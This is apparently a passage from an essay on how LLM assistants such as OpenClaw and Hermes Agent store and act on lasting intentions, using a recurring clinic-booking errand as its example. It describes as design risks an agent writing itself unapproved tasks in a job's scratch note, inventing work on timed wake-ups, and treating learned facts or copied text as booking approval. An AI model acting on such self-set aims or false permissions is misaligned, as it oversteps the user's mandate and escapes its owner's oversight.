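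This suits what happens within a single Monday's run. The agent sets out to get an appointment, which requires logging in, which turns out to require a new password. Once it has reset the password, that goal is complete and the agent returns to logging in, with the appointment goal still open beneath it.

Zeng and colleagues tested Hippocam on conversations that switch back and forth between tasks. It scored 88.7%, while Letta with the same model scored 50.4%. When they hid the purposes from the model that condenses finished work, Hippocam's score dropped by 23.1 points, compared with 7.3 when the tasks came one at a time. The share of irrelevant filler it kept rose from 14% to 63%. A stated purpose evidently also helps an agent decide what is worth remembering.

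But a stack is a poor place to keep the clinic request between Mondays. By definition, everything the agent does after opening a purpose has to serve that purpose until it closes. A soup recipe doesn't serve the search for a doctor, so the agent would have to close the search before helping with the recipe or treat the recipe as part of the search. Only a purpose as broad as "help this user" could stay at the bottom of the stack all month, and the agent wouldn't know from that to check a portal.

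### Which to use

A plain list in every prompt is probably enough for an assistant with a strong model, a handful of open requests and a user who writes most days. The list takes almost no work to build, and the clinic entry will already be in the prompt when the user mentions a new GP.

Typed records become more worthwhile as the number of errands grows, the gaps between actions get longer, or mistakes become harder to undo. They also suit small models, and services where a person has to see which tasks are outstanding. An assistant that books medical appointments for thousands of people should have them, if only so that its operators can find every pending booking when a clinic closes. PRO-MEMORY's kind of record is better when the way to carry out an intention may change before it is time to act. PIS's kind is better when the action is known in advance and code should control as much as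 possible. A stack suits a job already under way, especially one with many steps and interruptions.

An assistant can also combine these approaches. For the clinic, a scheduler would read a typed record containing the Monday trigger, the status and a link to the user's original message. Each run would use a stack to work through the login and the booking. Every prompt would include a one-line reminder that the search is still on and why, so that the assistant can notice if a remark about a new doctor conflicts with it.

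## Telling the user's intentions from the agent's own

A typed record can show that the clinic search is still open without showing who wanted it. Suppose an assistant's store contains the line "Check the clinic's portal every Monday." The user may have asked for this. The operator, who sets up and runs the assistant, may have instructed it to check the portal for everyone on a waiting list. Or the model may have written the line itself because the user had asked about the portal three Mondays in a row and it expected them to ask again the next Monday.

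The origin of an intention matters when circumstances change. If the user says "forget about the clinic", the agent should drop both the user's errand and its own idea, but the operator's instruction might serve another purpose, such as keeping the waiting list accurate. If the portal starts charging for each login, the agent can drop its own idea at once, but it should ask before abandoning something the user requested.

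### Authorship and authority

The wording of a memory entry is poor evidence of its origin, because the model often writes the entry regardless of where the information came from. Letta agents, for example, edit their own memory blocks. "I intend to check the portal" may paraphrase a user's request, and "The user wants weekly checks" may be the model's guess.

Who thought of an errand also doesn't determine whether the agent may carry it out. Ferreira separates the origin of a goal from the mandate, an authorisation to act on someone's behalf that the person can revoke. Both differ from ownership, the power to keep the agent running or shut it down. A vendor can own an agent while a customer holds the mandate over it. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent keeps running but may no longer book appointments for that customer.

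In Ferreira's classification, whether an agent is autonomous or acts for someone else depends only on its mandate. An agent without a mandate is autonomous even if a person gave it its goals. An assistant that checks the portal on its own initiative is still acting for the user if its mandate covers the check. The mandate might cover looking at the portal but not booking a slot.

A store therefore needs evidence of both origin and permission:

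| | User's request | Operator's instruction | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of origin | A link to the user's message | The instruction and a record of who edited it | The run in which the model wrote it, and what the model had read |
| Permission to act | The request, within its limits | The operator's authority, within what the user has accepted | An existing mandate that covers it, or new approval |
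| Who can end it | The user | The operator | The user, the operator or the agent |

Shen similarly wants the program to give the model each goal's owner and constraints, and the model to reply with a decision to continue, revise or escalate. The owner and constraints are most reliable when the program stores them outside the entry's text. Otherwise, a model that copied "The owner has approved all bookings" from an email into memory would accidentally create a false record of permission.

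### The files and labels in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a program that turns a language model into a personal assistant, which people reach through chat services such as Discord. It builds much of the agent from text files that the user can open and edit. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describe the main ones:

| File or store | What it holds | Who writes it | When the model sees it |
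|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions and priorities | People only | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | People; the agent's own rights are unclear | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and active projects | A background process, or the agent at the user's request | Every session, if its origin qualifies |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | The same | The main private session, if its origin qualifies |
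| Daily notes | Observations from the agent's work | The agent | When it looks them up |
| Intents and scheduled jobs | Things to do at an event or time | Tools that the agent operates for the owner | When the trigger fires |

The "people only" rule may not be technically enforced, since the agent's file tools work by default in the folder that holds these files. On a personal installation, the user and the operator are usually the same person, whom OpenClaw calls the owner.

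The program labels each indexed memory with one of four origins. "Owner" covers what the owner typed in a trusted channel, and "agent" covers what the agent derived from something the owner provided. "Untrusted" covers web pages, tool output and other people in a group chat. "System" covers runtime instructions, such as the text that opens a scheduled run. The program stores the labels in database columns that the model can't change by writing prose. If the program can't establish an origin, it never assumes "owner".

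The labels determine what can enter long-term memory. A background process, which OpenClaw also calls dreaming, promotes useful material from daily notes and transcripts to MEMORY.md. It rejects anything untrusted or from the system, however often the agent has looked it up. If the agent reads "Always book the first slot" on the clinic's website, everything it writes for the rest of that turn counts as untrusted, because the web tool marks its results as coming from the network. The restriction ends with the user's next message. It doesn't apply if the agent reads the same sentence in a local file, which OpenClaw acknowledges as a gap.

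These labels separate the owner from outsiders better than they separate the owner's aims from the agent's. The label "agent" would apply both to a faithful summary of the clinic request and to "I should find the user a better clinic", if the model inferred that from the user's complaints. To tell the two apart, someone would need a link to the original message and would have to read it.

Nous Research's Hermes Agent uses almost the same file names but divides the writing differently. According to the company's *Which File Does What?*, the user writes SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, while the agent writes USER.md and MEMORY.md with a memory tool. Users can require the agent to get their approval for each save. The program copies both memory files into the system prompt only at the start of a session, so a note the agent saves during one session doesn't appear there until the next.

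### What wakes the agent

OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026 describes a "heartbeat", a model call that ran every 30 minutes by default. Users could put a checklist for it in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw has since retired that file and, according to its *Heartbeat migration*, now makes each recurring check an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt and timing. A new installation gets one such job, "Proactive check", which normally runs every half hour in the agent's main conversation when nothing else is going on.

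OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the scheduler runs outside the model and keeps its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. It can't start jobs while the program is off. When it starts one, the model receives the workspace instructions, the job's prompt and the job's private note, called "scratch". A job can use an existing conversation or start with a fresh context. A fresh run might not load MEMORY.md, because OpenClaw recommends loading that file only in the main private session. In that case, the Monday check could miss a saved line about the user's new doctor.

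Operators can put broader instructions in AGENTS.md. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends stating what the agent may do, what triggers it, what needs approval, and when to stop and ask for help. For the clinic, the order might allow the agent to read the portal, require approval for any booking, and tell it to report two failed logins in a row. A job then triggers the agent on Monday morning. This keeps permission separate from timing, but the agent needs both, since OpenClaw warns that "standing orders without triggers become suggestions".

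### An intention with an owner

OpenClaw has a typed store for events with no set time. *Standing intents* defines each record by a description, trigger keywords, a channel and sender, an expiry date and a limit on how often it can fire. Only a recognised owner can create a record through the agent. The program compares the keywords with each incoming message without calling a model. If every word of one trigger appears, the program adds the description to the prompt as hidden text. By default, a record can fire three times, at least 24 hours apart, and expires after 90 days.

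This could help with the clinic's stop condition. On 7 October the user asks the agent to create a record that says "Ask whether to stop the Monday clinic checks", with "new GP" and "new doctor" as triggers. When the user later writes "my new GP says I should sleep more", the first trigger matches, and the model has the reminder in its context while it writes its reply. If the user writes "Dr Patel has agreed to take me on", neither trigger matches. By default, the record also doesn't fire if the user mentions the GP in a different channel. It expires on 5 January, but the Monday job continues, so the user would need to set a later expiry date if the search might last into spring.

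OpenClaw never infers a cancellation from ordinary conversation, so a model that misreads a joke can't cancel an intention by mistake. But the clinic errand also stays open until someone cancels it. The sample record above leads only to a question.

Against the five checks, the stores compare as follows:

| Check | Standing order | Scheduled job | Standing intent | Line in MEMORY.md |
|---|---|---|---|---|
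| States an aim | Yes, with limits | Yes, if the prompt includes it | Yes | If the wording does |
| Survives the session | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it expires | Usually, though dreaming may merge or replace it |
| Comes up without a request | Half: it is in every session but starts none | Yes, while the program is running | At an event, but only when a message arrives | Half |
| Governs action | Probably, when a job calls for it | Probably | The model still has to follow the hidden text | Uncertain |
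| Can be revised and retired | By editing the file | Yes; a run may also be able to remove its own job | Yes, explicitly | Yes, but it has no enforced end |

A standing order combined with a job best distinguishes the user's intentions from the agent's own, and both can come from identifiable people. OpenClaw keeps a job's creator on record even when someone else manages it, and changing the job's permissions requires matching owner authority. An auditor could then trace a Monday booking to the account that scheduled it, not just to the last person who edited it.

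### Where an agent can set itself something to do

OpenClaw's safeguards leave a few ways for an agent's own idea to lead to later action. In one of them, the agent's suggestion becomes an authorised task only when the user agrees. When the user has asked for much the same thing several times, the agent can propose a schedule. It states the task and time in plain words, waits for confirmation, then runs the job once as a test.

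OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments* describes a feature in the June 2026 version that went further. A hidden model call read recent exchanges and looked for follow-ups nobody had requested. If the user mentioned an interview, it could save a check-in for the day after. It could also save the agent's own promise to return to something once circumstances had changed. The feature was off by default and sent at most three check-ins a day unless the user changed the limit. The old heartbeat delivered the messages, and the model had no tools in these runs, so the agent could ask how the interview went but couldn't contact the employer.

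Scratch gives the agent more freedom, because an agent can rewrite a job's scratch during a run and the next run includes it. Suppose the half-hourly check at nine finds nothing to report, and the model writes "Compare waiting times at other clinics" in the scratch. At half past nine that line appears in the prompt, though no person has asked for the comparison or approved it. An agent can't edit another job's scratch this way, and scheduled runs can't supply candidates for long-term memory. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't mention origin labels for scratch, so a reader may have to work out from the run history whether the owner or the model wrote a line.

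Hermes Agent can also create and edit its own scheduled jobs when a user asks, according to Nous Research. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a "don't-invent-work guard" for the agent's timed wake-ups within a session, an instruction to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. The designers evidently expected that a model called at regular intervals would otherwise invent work.

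### Keeping a goal over many runs

Goal drift usually means that an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Shen uses the term for a related problem, in which an agent fails to notice that a goal has expired or that later information contradicts it. Shen proposes measuring the agent's precision and recall in flagging such goals. An agent can score perfectly on both and still neglect goals that are still valid, so testers also need to measure whether it acts on those.

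The results of the experiments with delayed errands and simulated people are hard to combine because the experiments changed different parts of the system. Researchers have varied the memory extensively in PM-Bench, but the user assigns every errand. E2Sim stopped characters from getting new goals, which didn't show whether a character would abandon a goal it already had. In Smallville, the researchers gave Isabella the aim of throwing a party.

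One way to prevent drift is to place commitments where learning can't alter them. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, propose this for robots in places such as hospitals, where auditors certify a particular configuration. The agent's certified commitments are in a manifest M. Its experiences go into an event log E, and a fixed rule f turns them into general facts S:

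S = f(E)

The certificate is a hash of the manifest, h(M), a short code that changes if any byte of the manifest does. Since neither E nor S is an input to h, the robot can learn that it needs 25 newtons to grip a glass cup without changing its certificate. In a synthetic test with 1,000 decisions and ten random seeds, learned facts reduced unproductive attempts by an average of 79.8% compared with a baseline with calibrated confidence estimates, and the certificate stayed the same throughout.

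The hash is unchanged by definition. It guarantees the text of the commitments, but the agent's behaviour also depends on S. An assistant's manifest might require approval for every booking, and its learned facts might include "The user always approves morning slots." If the planner starts treating that fact as approval, the agent has drifted even though the hash is still correct. A hash can rule out an edited goal as the explanation for a change in behaviour.

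### What a self-written "I intend to" amounts to

Suppose the scratch contains "I intend to compare waiting times at Northside before suggesting another clinic", and the agent does so on its next run. People disagree about whether the agent had an intention between the two runs.

On one view the agent did have an intention of its own, because the model, the store and the loop together play the role that Bratman and colleagues give to a plan. If the stored sentence reliably governs what the agent goes on to consider and do, it is hard to say what else an intention would require. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a foundation model as a stateless engine that becomes an agent when a program embeds it in a persistent loop. By that account the intention belongs to the whole system and can persist while the model is inactive between runs, just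 as a sleeping person still intends to catch a train. An intention can also depend on an external record. Someone who writes "ring the surgery" in a diary and would otherwise forget still intends to ring.

The opposing view is that each run reads a note and makes a new decision. Its defenders can accept that the note affects what happens, but they argue that the model would respond the same way to an equally authoritative note from anyone. If a stranger replaced "Northside" with "Eastgate" overnight, the model would probably compare waiting times at Eastgate and describe this as its plan. A person who found a forged entry in their diary might notice that they had never made that decision. The note may also have less effect than it appears to, because the model can see that the user needs a doctor and that waiting times matter, and might make the comparison on those grounds alone. In that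 case the earlier decision has no influence of its own, whereas Cohen and Levesque's account of intention requires a choice that persists.

The forgery argument is weaker than it looks, because people with poor memories also act on false records, and origin labels could let an agent detect some forgeries. The point about reasons is harder to answer. An agent that reconsiders its plan from scratch each time, and happens to reach the same conclusion, will look committed until the reasons are evenly balanced or turn slightly against the plan.

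This suggests a test with two equally good clinics. In one condition the store contains only the facts about both. In the other it also contains "I'll try Northside first." If the agent picks each clinic about half the time without the sentence and Northside nearly always with it, the earlier choice affects its behavior separately from the reasons for that choice. Next, the tester attributes the same sentence to the user, to the agent and to an unknown web page. An agent that obeys all three equally is following stored notes regardless of their source. If it instead keeps to the user's choice, reconsiders its own when there is good reason and ignores the web page, it is treating its own past decisions as a distinct kind of commitment, which is closer to what the first view claims.

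### Deleting, changing and swapping

Other tests determine whether an entry governs the agent's behavior at all. If it doesn't, the first view is wrong about that entry, which settles the dispute.

If the agent continues after the entry is deleted, something else is producing the behaviour. In a version of this test, Bei and colleagues discarded PRO-MEMORY's pending intentions and its score barely fell, but the user's original words were probably still available. A clean test has to remove those words too. In OpenClaw, this would mean searching the daily notes and transcripts, because its command for forgetting selected sessions doesn't cover every retained copy.

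To **change the entry**, the tester replaces "Northside" with "Eastgate" and leaves everything else alone. If the agent follows the new text, the entry controls its behavior. That result fits both views, because a system can be committed to a corrupted plan and a fresh reader can follow an altered note. PRO-MEMORY again provides partial evidence, since leaving finished intentions open led to more false alarms, which shows that a record's status influences behavior. PM-Bench's reschedulings and cancellations are different because the user announces the change.

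One test is to replace the model halfway through an errand and give the new model the same store. If the new model carries on, the continuity lies in the store and the loop. Defenders of the first view will count this as the same intention in a system with a new part, while the other side will reply that any competent reader can follow a note. If the new model drops the errand, the old one was contributing something that the record didn't contain. Shen predicts failures of this kind, in which a goal record stays the same but a new model interprets its constraints differently. Shen also proposes testing whether goals survive such upgrades, but reports no results. PM-Bench comparisons don't test this either, because they use one acting model for the whole week.

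Users may already be making this swap by accident. According to Nous Research, Hermes Agent chooses the model for a scheduled job when the job starts. It uses the current main model unless the user has fixed a model for that job or for all jobs. A Monday check created under one model can therefore run under another after the user changes the main model, even if the user never edits the check.

One test has the user ask for something incompatible with the plan, such as a phone call at the time of the appointment. An agent with a commitment should notice the conflict and either keep to the plan or explicitly reopen it. A stored plan that the agent drops without comment fails the fourth check. TriggerBench's distracting version is milder, because the model can answer the unrelated request and still give the reminder. A stricter version would vary the source of the stored aim. The agent should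 quickly drop an aim that was its own idea, ask when the user has made two incompatible requests, and refer the user to the operator when an operator's rule blocks the request.

These PRO-MEMORY and TriggerBench results concern aims that came from the user. OpenClaw's scratch would be a convenient place to start running the same tests on an aim that an agent wrote for itself, because the owner can read, replace or remove the scratch with a single command between runs. Each version would need repeated runs, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the agent compared waiting times at Northside in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in 3 of 20 without it, the sentence would account for most of the behaviour. If the counts were 18 and 17, the agent would have been deciding from the other text in the prompt.
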